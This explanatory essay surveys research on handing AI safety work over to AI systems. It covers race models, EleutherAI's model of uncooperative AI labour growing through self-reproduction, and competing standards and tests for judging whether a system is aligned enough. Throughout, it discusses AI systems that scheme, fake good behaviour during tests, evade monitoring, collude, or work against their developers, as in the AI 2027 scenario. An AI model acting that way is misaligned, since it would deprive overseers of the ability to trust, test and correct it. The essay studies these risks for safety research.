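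Companies could also assign most of their automated researchers to alignment. Gao doubts they would, because they could already put far more people on alignment and haven't. OpenAI's reported failure to give its Superalignment team the promised computing power supports his view. He also expects many companies to automate research at about the same time, so most of the world's automated research capacity would have to shift to alignment. A company that shifted alone would fall behind, because better capabilities speed up later capability research more than better alignment speeds up later alignment research.

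Finally, he considers the possibility that alignment, or an agreement to slow down, turns out to be easy. He thinks people easily underestimate how hard alignment is and that the stakes are too high to count on luck. He is not very confident in the model as a whole. Its two lines are assumptions, and the argument about automation would work much the same if each field were approaching a broad zone instead of a line.

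### When the safety line moves

Gao's finish lines are fixed, but what counts as safe could change as research progresses. Carlsmith sketches this in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, where a developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built so far, and its safety range is the most powerful AI it could build safely. Safety research extends the range.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a similar idea as a game between two firms. Each firm chooses how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed, while a safety threshold rises steadily whatever they do. There is no risk as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time. The risk can jump as soon as the firm crosses the threshold, and it never falls as the firm moves further above it.

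The firms could keep growing forever without any risk if they stayed exactly level with the threshold. If the danger of crossing it is low enough, they race past it. If the danger is high enough, staying level is stable and constant racing is not. At intermediate levels of danger, both are stable, as in the step version of Armstrong and colleagues' race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the rival will keep racing whatever the leader does. Racing at once is worth 0.3448 to the leader, and waiting until the rival catches up before resuming the race is worth 0.3396, so the leader races.

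Firms pause to let safety catch up if it is only slightly behind, but beyond a certain gap they race on, because waiting would mean losing too much growth while the risk continued. A developer that had already gone too far past a real threshold might likewise abandon it.

Fudenberg and Koh assume a threshold, so their results describe how firms would respond to one. A model can show whether a threshold could arise without being assumed only if it represents how AI systems shape their successors.

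### A model of AI systems that build AI systems

David Johnston of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a model of this kind in 2026. It divides the AI labour used to build more AI into two pools, cooperative and uncooperative. Cooperative work makes future systems easier to oversee and correct, uncooperative work makes this harder, and each tends to produce more of its own kind. The model classifies each task separately, so an AI system that acts uncooperatively 5% of the time adds to both pools.

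The uncooperative pool grows by reproducing itself and through what Johnston calls leakage, the uncooperative behaviour that people and cooperative AI systems produce by accident, for instance through a badly designed training task. The model includes no leakage in the other direction, because Johnston thinks carelessness is unlikely to make a system more cooperative.

People and cooperative AI systems counter misbehaviour by detecting and fixing it. They might retrain the model, clean its training data or filter its output. Detection gets harder because uncooperative systems work on evading it. It also gets harder because more AI labour produces more complicated systems, which can fail in new ways even if no system is trying to hide them.

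The main equation is

*qᵤ*′ = *γ* · (*Fᵤ* / *F* − *qᵤ*)

- *qᵤ* is the uncooperative share of all AI labour.
- *qᵤ*′ is how fast that share changes. Johnston measures this against the growth of AI labour instead of the calendar, and one unit is the time in which AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.7.
- *Fᵤ* is the amount of new uncooperative labour.
- *F* is the total amount of new labour, so *Fᵤ* / *F* is the uncooperative share of what is new.
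- *γ* is how quickly new systems replace old ones. Johnston sets it at 1.75, based on how often companies release major models.

The share of uncooperative labour therefore moves towards its share of new production. If 5% of existing labour is uncooperative but 8% of new labour is, the overall share rises. Most of the model's content is in the formula for *Fᵤ*:

*Fᵤ* = (1 − *O*) · (*L* + *k* · *qᵤ*)

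*O* is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have both detected and fixed. *L* is leakage, and *k* is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour. Johnston's central estimates are that developers detect 50% of misbehaviour and have fixed 28%, and that 6.2% of the labour of people and cooperative AI leaks. The central estimate for *k* is 1, which means that neither pool reproduces itself better than the other.

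People currently contribute about five times as much to AI development as AI does. With these estimates, about 5.1% of new production is uncooperative, so the existing share of 5% barely changes. If human labour were negligible but nothing else had changed, the figure would be about 8%. People produce uncooperative AI at the same rate as cooperative AI does, but their work reduces the share of new production that comes from uncooperative AI reproducing itself. This effect disappears as AI labour grows and human labour doesn't.

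### From 5% to 25%

In the central run, the uncooperative share rises from 5% and settles at about 25%. AI labour matches human labour after about a year. The uncooperative share reaches 10% roughly 1.4 years later, when AI contributes ten times as much labour as people do, and takes more than another three years to pass 20%. These timings assume that AI labour keeps doubling about every five months.

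Johnston treats any share of uncooperative labour above 10% as high risk. He calls this figure somewhat arbitrary, and nothing in the model's equations changes at that level. He sets it low partly because the model works best when cooperative labour is far larger than uncooperative labour. The model leaves out what a large uncooperative pool might do, such as attack the cooperative one, and how people might respond if they saw the uncooperative pool growing.

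Any one of the following changes brings the final share below 10%:

| What changes | Central estimate | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative AI | 6.2% | below about 3% |
| Reproduction of uncooperative labour, relative to cooperative (*k*) | 1 | below 0.7 |
| Monitoring, relative to evasion | evasion has a twofold advantage | about 3 times as much monitoring |
| Speed of fixing known misbehaviour | half fixed in about 4 months | about 6 times as fast |

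Leakage and reproduction are mostly outside developers' control, but developers can choose to spend more on monitoring and repair. Even extremely fast repair leaves the share at about 8%, because developers can fix only what they have found.

The model's inputs are weakly supported. The starting share of 5% is double the rate at which tests and monitors catch models misbehaving, about 2.5%, on the guess that they miss half. More importantly, Johnston treats all this misbehaviour as if it reproduced itself, although hardly any of it does today. He expects that to change as AI systems do more of the work of building AI. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself, the final share is about 1.5%. The 25% figure is therefore better evidence about which quantities matter than about where AI development is heading.

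To allow for the uncertainty, Johnston ran the model many times with different values, and 35% of the runs ended well, below the 10% line. Of the runs in which observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's at the point when AI labour matched human labour, 60% ended well, compared with 29% of the runs in which it was higher. But every good run had a bad counterpart whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely.

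### Does a single moment decide the outcome?

EleutherAI's post concludes that no discrete handoff event decides whether people keep control. In its model, the point when AI labour overtakes human labour has no special significance, because the processes that determine the outcome operate long before and after it. Johnston thinks a handoff does happen, but as a long process that people have to manage throughout, so being well prepared on a particular date would not be enough.

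A smooth failure can still be fast. In runs where the share ended above 20%, it typically crossed that level about 1.4 years after AI labour matched human labour. In the fastest tenth of those runs, it crossed at about the time AI labour matched human labour.

Much of the smoothness comes from how Johnston built the model, as he acknowledges. He keeps leakage, reproduction and the speed of repair constant throughout each run, and a smooth equation with constant rates produces a smooth curve. When he makes leakage jump instead, failure is abrupt. He does this to imitate AI 2027, a scenario in which an AI called Agent-3 is unreliable but its successor, Agent-4, works against its developers. He represents Agent-4 by raising leakage to 90%, and almost all labour is then uncooperative by the time AI labour reaches a hundred times human labour. Keeping the uncooperative share to just over 10% would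 take thirty times as much monitoring and repair.

Smaller fluctuations matter too. When Johnston let reproduction and leakage vary over time, the proportion of runs that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on how large and how extreme the variations were. A temporary lapse can do lasting damage that a temporary improvement doesn't make up for.

The model also cannot represent a decision to hand over. The amount of human labour is fixed, so people never stop checking and matter less only because AI labour grows. In the central estimate, AI is also as good at monitoring, relative to building AI, as people are, so replacing human monitors with cooperative AI ones carries no penalty. In reality, a company might dismiss its human reviewers or give AI systems control of its computers on a particular day, and this could change several rates at once.

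Averaging over many tasks hides another possible jump. If one AI system does most of a company's research and is a schemer, the uncooperative share could go from a few per cent to nearly everything with a single release. So the model gives good reason to think that control can be lost gradually, but does little to rule out a sudden loss.

### A threshold in the starting point or in the rates

A process can have a threshold at its start, where slightly better initial conditions lead to a different outcome, as in the basin of good deference. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a research programme that similarly works only if the first generation of AI is not scheming.

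The threshold could instead be in the rates. Every starting point then leads to the same outcome, but a small change in how often systems go wrong, or in how well people correct them, can change that outcome a lot.

According to EleutherAI's post, the initial uncooperative share in this model does not affect where the share ends up. Lowering it only delays the rise to 25%. However, EleutherAI's plain-language explainer, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, reports that small changes in the rates can tip the central case into a full takeover by uncooperative labour.

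The equations show how the two kinds of threshold are related. This table gives the levels at which the uncooperative share stops changing once human labour is negligible and monitoring has had time to adjust. The post reports the 25%, and the other figures follow from its equations when only *k* changes:

| Reproduction of uncooperative labour (*k*) | Where low starts settle | Share above which uncooperative labour takes over |
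|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 25% | 93% |
| 1.02 | 30% | 73% |
| 1.03 | 35% | 61% |
| 1.04 | none | takes over from any level |

So the model has a threshold in the starting point, but in the central case it is at 93%, far above any plausible start and far outside the range where Johnston trusts the model. As *k* rises, the two levels move towards each other, and both disappear somewhere between 1.03 and 1.04. The same thing happened in the ball-and-bowl example when each generation introduced too much new misalignment. Leakage has a similar limit of about 8% if *k* stays at 1. Johnston's estimates of current leakage range from 6.2% to 8.3%, so they are compatible with either outcome.

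This tipping point would be hard to notice, because just beyond it uncooperative AI labour takes over very slowly. With *k* = 1.04, total AI labour would grow more than a trillionfold while the uncooperative share rose from 40% to 50%. The difference between 1.03 and 1.04 is therefore unimportant to a developer, and the danger comes from rates well beyond the tipping point, like the leakage in the AI 2027 case.

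If the model is right, the pass mark would have to apply to the whole process of building AI rather than to the first system, and people would have to keep checking that the process still met it. A developer could hand safety research to an unusually well-aligned AI and gain only some time, unless leakage was also low enough, and monitoring and repair good enough, to keep later systems cooperative.

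However, Johnston keeps leakage constant, which he says is probably too simple. This leaves out the main reason to care about the first system, which is that it might make its successors better aligned. Leakage would then fall from one generation to the next, at a rate that depended on how good the first system was. In that case, the first system's quality could still determine where the process ends up.

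## How good is good enough?

Leike's 2022 proposal depends on a system being "sufficiently aligned". In the forum discussion, a reader complained that the phrase needed unpacking and tried to do so with a counting argument. The reader supposed that, among all possible documents of 10,000 bits (about 200 words), 2²⁰⁰ are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, but only 2¹⁰⁰ of those would lead to an aligned AI. Picking promising proposals at random would then turn up a working one about once in 10³⁰ tries. The reviewer can't improve these odds, because the proposals that fail look just as good as those that work. On this account, a system is sufficiently aligned if its proposals are likely to be correct when they look promising.

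Another participant replied that the same counting argument would rule out human researchers, because most persuasive proposals a person could write are also wrong. Human researchers do better than chance partly because they try to get the answer right, and reviewers rely on that good faith without noticing it.

The reader's definition doesn't set a level, because "likely" could mean 60% or 99.9%. It also covers only written proposals, but a system that takes over safety research would run experiments, build its successors and decide when to stop. Researchers who have tried to set a level compare the system with the people it would replace, the best human experts, or the developer's other options.

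### Better than the people it replaces

Clymer sets two conditions for handing a task to a group of AI agents. The agents must be more capable than the humans they replace on every dimension that matters for the task, and they must be more trustworthy. He uses "more trustworthy" to mean that the agents are about as safe as they appear to be, so that they will remain safer than human researchers until they finish the task. An agent that behaved well only during testing would fail the second condition, however well it behaved in the tests.

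How strict these conditions are depends on the task. A developer could ask the agents to create a safe superintelligence, to build one more capable successor, or only to advise on whether to trust them with either job. The same agents might be better than human staff at building a successor but lack the foresight to carry the work all the way to a safe superintelligence.

Clymer thinks human oversight is a lower standard than people assume. Human overseers can leak secrets, poison training data, collude with misaligned AI systems or make mistakes. They want partly to do their jobs well and partly to win their colleagues' approval.

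However, people are safe partly because of circumstances that AI systems do not share. A researcher who took a bribe from an AI would risk losing their job and reputation, and might die in the takeover that followed. An AI that expects its developers to discard it after the project has less to lose, so it could be less safe than a human researcher with exactly the same motives. Clymer suggests giving AI systems similar incentives, such as a share of the benefits of AI or a bonus for catching one another's misbehaviour, but he considers this weaker assurance than alignment.

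The trust condition is about behaviour, so even agents with bad motives could in principle meet it. Clymer imagines agents that monitor and test one another, so that several would have to misbehave at about the same time to do any damage. He compares them to the subjects of a hated dictator who stays in power because they can't coordinate against him. He wants this only as a second layer of defence, since agents will eventually become capable enough to break out of it.

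Like Clymer's induction, these conditions show only whether AI agents would be safer than humans. Clymer does not try to judge absolute risk, which would depend on things that are very hard to estimate, such as whether the agents will run into safety problems they have no time to solve. He assumes that the project stays the same except that AI agents replace the humans, so he only has to compare the two groups.

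This standard can be met even when both options are terrible. If continued human oversight carried a 40% risk of catastrophe and the agents would lower it to 35%, handing over would pass. An absolute limit on risk would reject both. Greenblatt suggested one in a comment on *The Checklist*, an account of what an AI company has to do to succeed at safety. His limit was a risk of takeover, escape or severe sabotage below 0.5% over the whole period in which AI can replace people in remote jobs but is not yet broadly superhuman. He thought his own proposed precautions would probably not achieve this.

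Clymer's comparison also leaves out risks from other developers, and it includes only one alternative to handing over. A ten-year pause, if a developer could arrange one, might be a better option than relying on either AI agents or the developer's present staff.

### As good as the best experts

The people an AI system replaces may not be good enough at the job themselves. Greenblatt, in his essay for Redwood Research, suggests that a reasonable target is for AI systems to match top human experts at safety research and at judging how to make the whole situation go well. This includes thinking of important considerations, making good strategic decisions under great uncertainty and doing philosophy. The systems also need sound ways of forming and revising beliefs, especially where they rarely find out whether they were right. And they must apply themselves to the problem at least roughly as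 much as people do.

This is harder than outperforming ordinary staff, but more lenient than Clymer's capability condition in one respect. Greenblatt does not require AI systems to be better than people at every part of the work, as long as their strengths can make up for their weaknesses.

The systems would have to keep meeting this standard throughout an enormous amount of work. Greenblatt imagines up to hundreds of thousands of copies, each running for months at perhaps 50 times human speed. At that speed, each copy would do twelve and a half years of work in three months. Over that much work, a system might revise its aims as it learned more about its situation.

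Even so, Greenblatt guesses that most of the difficulty is in getting AI systems to match top experts safely over any reasonable period, such as a month. He thinks going from a month to a decade is easier, because systems that stay aligned for several years' worth of work can use some of it to make the alignment last longer. They would have to do this anyway, since they might complete only a year or two of work before building noticeably more capable successors.

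Yudkowsky also places the difficulty at the start but is much more pessimistic about it. To illustrate how trust could grow, Clymer described an AI that faithfully simulates Yudkowsky working for three months. It would help create a simulation of him working for six months, and so on up to decades. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to simulate him would already be dangerous, because a mind at that level starts to reflect on itself. Clymer accepted that this could happen by default, and said that preventing it was most of the problem humans had to solve.

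Gillen's argument about a ship that its builders can test only on a lake more directly challenges Greenblatt's guess. If an AI's worst flaws appear only after long reflection and large changes in circumstances, a month of good behavior is weak evidence of how it will behave over a decade, and extending the period of good behavior could be the hard part.

Greenblatt writes that nobody really knows how aligned is enough, and he does not claim that expert level is. He expects the chance of success to rise continuously as alignment improves. Unless the edge of the basin of good deference happens to lie near expert level, a system just short of that level would be only slightly riskier than one that reached it. He therefore thinks a developer in a hurry may do better to improve alignment as much as possible than to aim for a particular level.

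### Better than the alternatives

A developer whose system falls short of the best experts still has to decide whether to hand safety research to it. Greenblatt uses the term "indifference point" for the point at which handing over becomes better than the alternatives. This point depends on the developer's situation as well as on the system.

Suppose that handing over to a particular system carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. The alternative is for humans to keep working on alignment and hand over later, or to try something else entirely. These invented figures show how the decision could change as lead time runs out:

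| Lead time left | Risk of the best alternative | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15% | the alternative |
| 3 months | 25% | the alternative |
| 1 month | 40% | hand over |

The system is the same throughout the table and passes at one month only because the alternative has become worse. In practice, handing over would also become riskier as time ran out, because the AI systems would have less time to deal with outside risks, so the choice might change later than in the table, or not at all.

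Greenblatt accepts that the indifference point could eventually be extremely risky. He thinks that if little enough time is left, it could make sense to hand over even to systems that are probably scheming. He made a similar point in the discussion of *Types of Handoff to AIs*. Kokotajlo had proposed, as a first approximation, that people should hand trust only to trustworthy AI systems, and Greenblatt objected that it could well be right to give up control despite a serious chance of scheming. Kokotajlo replied that people should not normalise handing trust to untrustworthy systems just because somebody will probably do it. But he had already accepted that the other options might be worse, and he thought they disagreed little on substance.

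Kokotajlo's concern about normalising such a choice is reasonable, because a developer can lower this bar through its own bad decisions. If a company spends its lead time making its models more capable and then finds a rival a month behind, handing over looks better even though its system is no safer. The company could also exaggerate how bad the alternatives are.

The indifference point also depends on a person's aims. Greenblatt describes company leaders who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of AI takeover, than a 20% chance of building it with no such risk. A dangerous handover might be the best option for those leaders, but most other people would want them to choose the safer course.

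The developer's alternatives can also change. Clear evidence that handing over safety research would be dangerous might persuade a government to slow AI development, which would give the developer a better alternative. Greenblatt admits that this makes his definition somewhat circular, since the indifference point depends partly on what people do when they learn how risky a handover is.

Comparing the available options is still the right way to decide. But whether a system passes this test depends as much on the alternatives as on the system itself. A desperate developer could have good reason to gamble on a schemer, and it would be misleading to call that system "aligned enough".

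### What has to be aligned

So far, this discussion has treated alignment as a single quantity, but a system could be well aligned in one respect and badly in another. Redwood Research wants at least the following from AI systems that take over safety research:

- They do not scheme or seek power for their own ends.
- They make an honest effort even on hard-to-check tasks, such as choosing a company's safety strategy.
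- They resist drift. Their aims stay stable over years' worth of work, and they would still endorse those aims after thinking carefully about them.
- They remain correctable, as a corrigible AI would, and try to stop other AI systems from interfering with people's control.

A system can make an honest effort without applying every ability it has. Even the best experts don't fully control their biases, motivation or attention, yet they do good work. Greenblatt shows how unclear the idea of "trying" can be by asking whether a struggling drug addict is trying not to use drugs at the moment of injecting them. His minimum requirement is that if a system fails to apply an ability to its work, it doesn't use that ability against its developers.

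Staying correctable is harder for an AI than obeying a shutdown command, because its developers' instructions will not cover every situation. For example, the AI might be lobbying a government on which a rival's AI is using superhuman persuasion. Someone has to decide how persuasive the developers' AI may be. It could ask its developers, but it would first have to recognise that the decision was theirs.

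A reader of Clymer's post argued that alignment also includes skills. If a kind musician took charge of an economy, the results could be awful even if the kindness was real. Similarly, an AI that was nicer than any human during training might still reason badly about a new moral problem. Clymer replied that developers would check the agents' skills separately, and that agents following instructions would not have to solve new moral problems when the stakes were high. The reader pointed out that the agents would be making almost all the decisions about how to build their successors. Clymer's answer works for a narrow task with clear instructions, but it is hard to see how agents could avoid new moral problems in a full handoff.

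An average score across these properties would be a poor guide, because more effort doesn't make up for scheming: a hard-working schemer is more dangerous than a lazy one. The better measure is the probability that the handover goes well, which is high only if each property is very reliable. If success required all four properties, and each independently had a 95% chance of holding, all four would hold about 81% of the time. Reaching 95% overall would require about 98.7% for each. Real failures would probably overlap, since a schemer would not remain correctable either, so the requirement for each property would be somewhat lower.

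Extra time can make up for some shortcomings. Greenblatt suggests that if a developer has done a mediocre job of alignment, it could tell the AI systems to be very cautious about building more capable successors and to do much more safety work first. He adds that this doesn't help if the systems are scheming or if their judgement is bad enough. Handing over research therefore requires firm minimum standards on scheming and judgement, but how reliable the systems must be at ordinary research depends on how much lead time there is to correct mistakes.

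The main source of risk may also differ between developers. On the present course, Greenblatt expects somewhat more of the risk to come from systems that are not aligned, wise or competent enough than from systems that scheme. For a developer who takes reasonable precautions and has months of lead time, he expects most of the remaining risk to come from scheming, because the other problems are easier to fix with careful work.

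### Handing over one task at a time

If each property needs its own minimum, a system can be ready for some tasks before others, and a developer could hand over only the tasks it is ready for. Greenblatt suggests that the developer could also accept the results of a task without checking them but still restrict what the AI does during the task, for instance by denying it access to the computers that store the company's models.

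A developer might also trust an AI not to betray it but still not want the AI to make the decisions. Kokotajlo compares this to a nonprofit board choosing a chief executive. A candidate who would never deceive the board or resist dismissal might still have a different attitude to risk from the board's, and could lead the organisation in a direction the board didn't want. With such an AI, partial handoff would mean relying on its research while people kept control of the strategy.

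People who keep the final decisions may have little real control, like Kokotajlo's child king, especially if they rely on an AI's briefings, as a reader of *Types of Handoff to AIs* pointed out. Greenblatt doubts that reserving the highest-level strategic decisions for humans would lower the alignment requirements much. Task-by-task handoff reduces the requirements only if people can do the reserved tasks without depending on the AI's judgement.

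Developers could also limit what they ask AI systems to achieve, since a system could be good enough for a limited job without being good enough to run the world indefinitely. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* proposes that systems aligned only in some situations, and only up to some level of ability, should stay near human intelligence and pursue a few minimal goals, such as ending the immediate danger from AI, preventing coups and protecting people from superhuman persuasion. Questions such as how to settle space would wait until the systems understood human values better.

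According to the same post, people would stay busy after a handoff because AI systems that were weak at philosophy or long-range forecasting would consult human specialists. The systems might later return control because they had finished their limited job, or because they found they couldn't go further without becoming too capable to be safe. Even a misaligned system might return control if it were honest enough to report its misalignment, but a developer could hardly count on that combination of traits.

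Handing safety research back to humans also requires people who can still do it. A reader of the post argued that people would not keep their skills by advising AI systems, because they learn to judge difficult work by doing it themselves. Their reviews might sound competent long after they could no longer do comparable work, and nobody would notice the loss if the AI systems were doing well.

Greenblatt expects companies to rely on AI where it is profitable, which may not be where it is safest, and to avoid saying openly that they have handed anything over. He thinks deferring to AI in commercially important areas while making it more capable already involves most of the risk of a handoff. A company that does this but refuses to let AI help with hard-to-check safety questions could therefore take on most of that risk and get less of the benefit.

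### A system whose copies all fail together

The same system can meet one standard and fail another, for example when its failures are correlated. Suppose a project has a hundred human researchers, each with an independent 2% chance of turning against it in any given year. About two do so in a typical year, and the others can usually catch them. If a hundred copies of an AI replace these researchers, each copy may have only a 1% chance of turning against the project in a given year, but all hundred would turn together.

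The AI agents are twice as safe on average, and nothing goes wrong in 99 years out of 100. In the other year, no honest colleague is left to raise the alarm. The chance of at least one such year in a decade of work is almost 10%, and agents working at 50 times human speed finish a decade of work in about ten weeks.

If a developer compares one agent with one human, the copies meet the trust condition. They fail only because of Clymer's separate limit on correlated failures. A developer who looked only at how often each agent misbehaved would approve the system.

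A hundred copies of one excellent researcher would also fall short of Greenblatt's baseline for good alignment, which is a diverse group of fairly virtuous safety researchers.

Judged by the indifference point, a developer whose best alternative carries a 25% risk of catastrophe should accept a system that carries a 10% risk, however that risk arises. An absolute limit of 0.5% would still rule the system out.

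### A system that is good only at work people can check

Companies have more commercial reason to make AI good at programming and experiments than at conceptual work. Models are easier to train on tasks with a clear score, and Greenblatt sees little short-term commercial pressure to make AI good at questions whose answers won't be known soon. A system that is excellent at programming and experiments but poor at conceptual work might run a flawless experiment on the wrong question, or write a convincing but mistaken argument that its successor is safe.

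It fails Clymer's capability condition for any task that includes conceptual work, because the condition requires agents to beat the people they replace on every relevant dimension. It could meet the condition for a narrower task, such as improving a model's score on a sound test that people have already designed. Clymer also allows humans to supply skills that the agents lack.

Greenblatt argues that an AI system's strengths can compensate for some weaknesses, but not for a lack of wisdom, conceptual ability or strategic judgement. Systems need these from the start, he says, because deciding how to improve them safely already requires them. An author of the scenario *AI 2040* agrees that making AI philosophically competent enough may be very difficult and may not happen by default.

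Whether the system passes the indifference point depends on how its developer could fix its weakness in conceptual work. The developer could train a more capable model and hope that its conceptual work improves too, but greater general ability also makes scheming more likely. Greenblatt would rather improve the missing skills directly. The developer would first have to find out whether the system lacked the skill or wasn't trying, because bad philosophy looks much the same either way. More training in philosophy would help a system that lacked the skill, but it could make an unwilling one better at misleading people.

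Partial handoff suits this system best, although it limits the speed of the research. Suppose conceptual work makes up a fifth of a project and stays with people working at their usual pace. If the AI does everything else 30 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 4.4 times as fast, and it could never go more than five times as fast, however fast the AI became. People also have to actually do the conceptual work. If the AI chooses which experiments to run and which results to report, it is already doing some of that work, and people may not be checking it.

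### A system that matches experts who disagree

Requiring a system to be as good as the best experts doesn't settle which of them it should resemble. Greenblatt names four people whose epistemics he thinks would probably be good enough: Kokotajlo, Soares, Rohin Shah (who works on safety at Google DeepMind), and Jared Kaplan (a co-founder of Anthropic). He notes that they disagree with one another a great deal.

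Mistaken views might send AI systems down the wrong path and make them perhaps five times slower, but he doesn't think the risk would rise greatly as long as they had a moderate amount of time. Evidence would settle many of the disagreements, and there would be enough AI labour to follow several approaches at once. Developers could also combine systems that reason in different ways, or try to make them better calibrated than any human expert.

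That is a good answer where approaches can run side by side. But if two experts disagree about whether a company should train its next model this month or wait, the company can't do both. Combining several views also requires someone to decide how much each should count. The reader who described the musician pointed out that when AI systems disagree about values, we can't tell from their disagreement whether they are all reasoning well or all reasoning badly.

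Under Clymer's standard, disagreement is no special problem for this system, because the humans it replaces disagree too. Greenblatt similarly argues that disagreement among experts is a reason against handing over only when the alternative is a plan that doesn't depend on human alignment researchers, such as emulating human brains. He accepts that someone could still consider the absolute risk too high. The long dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano suggests that it might be, if equally capable AI systems would inherit the dispute and have only months to settle it.

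Experts who disagree about alignment will also disagree about the alternatives, so the indifference point doesn't avoid the problem. Someone who expects a careful handover to go well and a pause to collapse will want to hand over much earlier than someone who expects the reverse. Asking an AI that shares one expert's views whether it is good enough would not settle the matter, because it would give that expert's estimate.

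A mistake that experts share is harder to deal with than a disagreement, which at least shows that somebody is wrong. Yudkowsky's example is a foundation in 2020 that expects human-level AI around 2050 and wants to train an AI to tell it if that forecast is groundless. Whenever the foundation invites criticism, its judges give the prize to an essay that reassures them. An AI that learned from those judges could match their expertise and repeat their error. Clymer's answer is to train AI systems to imitate how reasonable people revise their views, rather than to repeat current opinions. That would help if the foundation could recognise good reasoning that led to an unwelcome conclusion, but the judges in Yudkowsky's example could not.

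## How could a developer tell that a system has passed?

Whatever standard a developer adopts, someone has to judge from the outside whether a particular system meets it. The main proposals are based on how employers assess people, with changes meant to account for a system that may be much better than people at passing tests.

### Assessing an AI like a job applicant

Clymer proposes three tests of ability, including interviews and work tests. In an interview, experts question the AI about how it thinks and makes decisions. He expects to learn a lot from this because the most capable people he knows can grasp an argument and answer it almost at once. In a work test, the company uses the AI on its ordinary projects and tracks how much staff still contribute and how often they just accept its suggestions. Work tests closely resemble the real job, but they only cover short tasks.

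A new AI has no track record of research over several years, so the third test creates a substitute. The developer removes all AI research from 2024 and 2025 from the training data, then asks the AI to make progress from where the field stood at the end of 2023. If it reaches many of the same results much faster, it can probably compete with human researchers over long periods. The test is so expensive that a company could run it only a few times. It also requires thorough filtering, since even a passing mention of a result on a web page left in the training data could reveal the answer.

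Clymer thinks tests like these can establish ability fairly easily. To establish trust, the developer has to predict how the AI will behave in work it hasn't done yet. Clymer assumes that an AI that behaves safely in tests will behave about as safely in similar real work, unless an intelligent adversary causes its behaviour to differ. The adversary could be an outsider who manipulates the AI while it works, someone who tampered with its training data, or the AI itself, if it fakes good behaviour during tests. Clymer thinks it would be odd for the safe behaviour to disappear if the developer has ruled out all three.

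No practical test closely resembles years of research, however, so Clymer would directly test only the start of the work and rely on the agents to test one another for the rest.

He would also have AI systems research whether to hand over. Under human supervision, they would do the equivalent of several years' work on the question, until more work seemed unlikely to change their answer. People couldn't read it all, but they could raise an objection, ask where the systems had dealt with it and read that part of the record. To test this sampling, another team would insert errors into the research and count how many the reviewers caught. A high score would be less reassuring about kinds of error that the team hadn't thought to insert.

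All of this depends on detecting an AI that fakes good behaviour. A reader asked Clymer what a developer should do after catching a model thinking about deception, since training the thought away might only make the model a better schemer. Clymer suggested training against one detection method and using another to check whether the deception was gone. The reader replied that the developer would mostly be unable to tell real progress from a detection method that had stopped working. Clymer agreed that the process would be tricky and require some paranoia.

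### Dealing first with whatever could make tests mislead

In the plan that Greenblatt sets out for Redwood Research, the developer first deals with anything that could make tests badly misleading. This includes scheming, data tampering, hijacks, and an AI that behaves differently simply because it can easily tell that it is in a test. Failures that appear only at large scale or after a long period of work need separate attention because they are hard to reproduce in a test. The developer then builds tests of ability and alignment and uses them to improve the system, taking care not to produce one that is good only at those tests.

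In practice, the developer would want to start improving the system before being sure that it wasn't scheming. If the system was scheming, a method that seemed to make it more conscientious might not do the same for an honest model. Greenblatt thinks it is still worth starting early, partly because lessons about ability are likely to carry over.

His plan assumes that ordinary changes in conditions won't by themselves make careful tests badly misleading. Gillen disputes this. Even if the assumption holds, some tests will be very different from the real work, because a company can't let an AI build a dangerous successor or lobby a government as a test.

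One way round this is to test the AI in a field that people understand better. For instance, it could do research starting from an early stage of string theory, and physicists could compare its results with what people later found. Greenblatt also suggests asking it to reproduce or improve on conceptual research that safety organisations have done but never published. To detect simpler kinds of misalignment, developers could give the AI an easy opportunity to misbehave, such as a chance to get a high score by cheating.

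Even if the real work is long, a trial can last a substantial fraction of that time. If the AI will work for ten months after the handover, a two-month trial covers a fifth of that period. At 50 times human speed, the trial amounts to more than eight years of human work. Greenblatt thinks the main difficulty is judging the results, because people might need years to check a project of that size in fields that depend on messy conceptual reasoning.

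He suggests measuring how much alignment depends on the quality of supervision. Developers could train several versions of a system, some with good checkers and others with poor ones, then assess them all as carefully as possible. If the versions with poor checkers behaved nearly as well, there would be some reason to expect good behaviour on tasks that nobody can check. If they behaved much worse, developers should expect trouble in the real work. Greenblatt doubts the results would be so clear. He expects testing to provide enough information to improve systems, but not a high level of assurance, and thinks it would probably be a huge mess if a company had to do it all in a few months.

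### Judging the output or the process

Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. A reader who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate could check the physics, or could find out which professors wrote it and how they work. In practice people combine the two. Reviewers take a human colleague's good faith for granted, but good faith is harder to establish in an AI, so its work may need closer checking.

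To judge the process behind an AI's work, developers have to use its behaviour on tasks they can check to predict its behaviour on tasks they can't. They can run experiments on its behaviour or use interpretability tools, which examine the model's internals. A schemer could corrupt the experiments, and perhaps the readings from the tools as well, which would leave developers with only the output to judge. Carlsmith would consider using AIs that might be scheming for research that people can check very reliably, but he finds the idea frightening. He would want the arrangement to be temporary, with the aim of doing enough research to rule out scheming in later systems.

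How well people can check an output depends on the kind of research. Research that aims to raise a number, such as a benchmark score, is easy to judge. What Carlsmith calls empirical alignment research is more like ordinary science. People have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and how to interpret it, but further experiments can show that they were wrong. Conceptual research, such as devising an overall safety strategy, can't be tested this way before people have to rely on it. A highly abstract theory doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense if it makes testable predictions, as Einstein's theory of relativity did.

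Carlsmith's plan is to automate empirical research first and use it to make conceptual research safe to automate. AI systems at the level of top experts could run huge numbers of experiments on how to judge AI work. They could compare ways of helping people check that work, study how training on one task affects behaviour on another, improve interpretability tools and look for better ways to detect scheming. Developers would then use the best methods to decide whether to trust an AI with conceptual questions. The first stage has begun with problems that have a clear score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, AI agents outperformed human researchers on one such problem.

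The plan would be circular if building the first trustworthy AI researcher required large amounts of conceptual work from AI. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it doesn't. He accepts that the safety argument for such a system would be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an estimate of the risk, but he thinks people may be able to do most of that work themselves.

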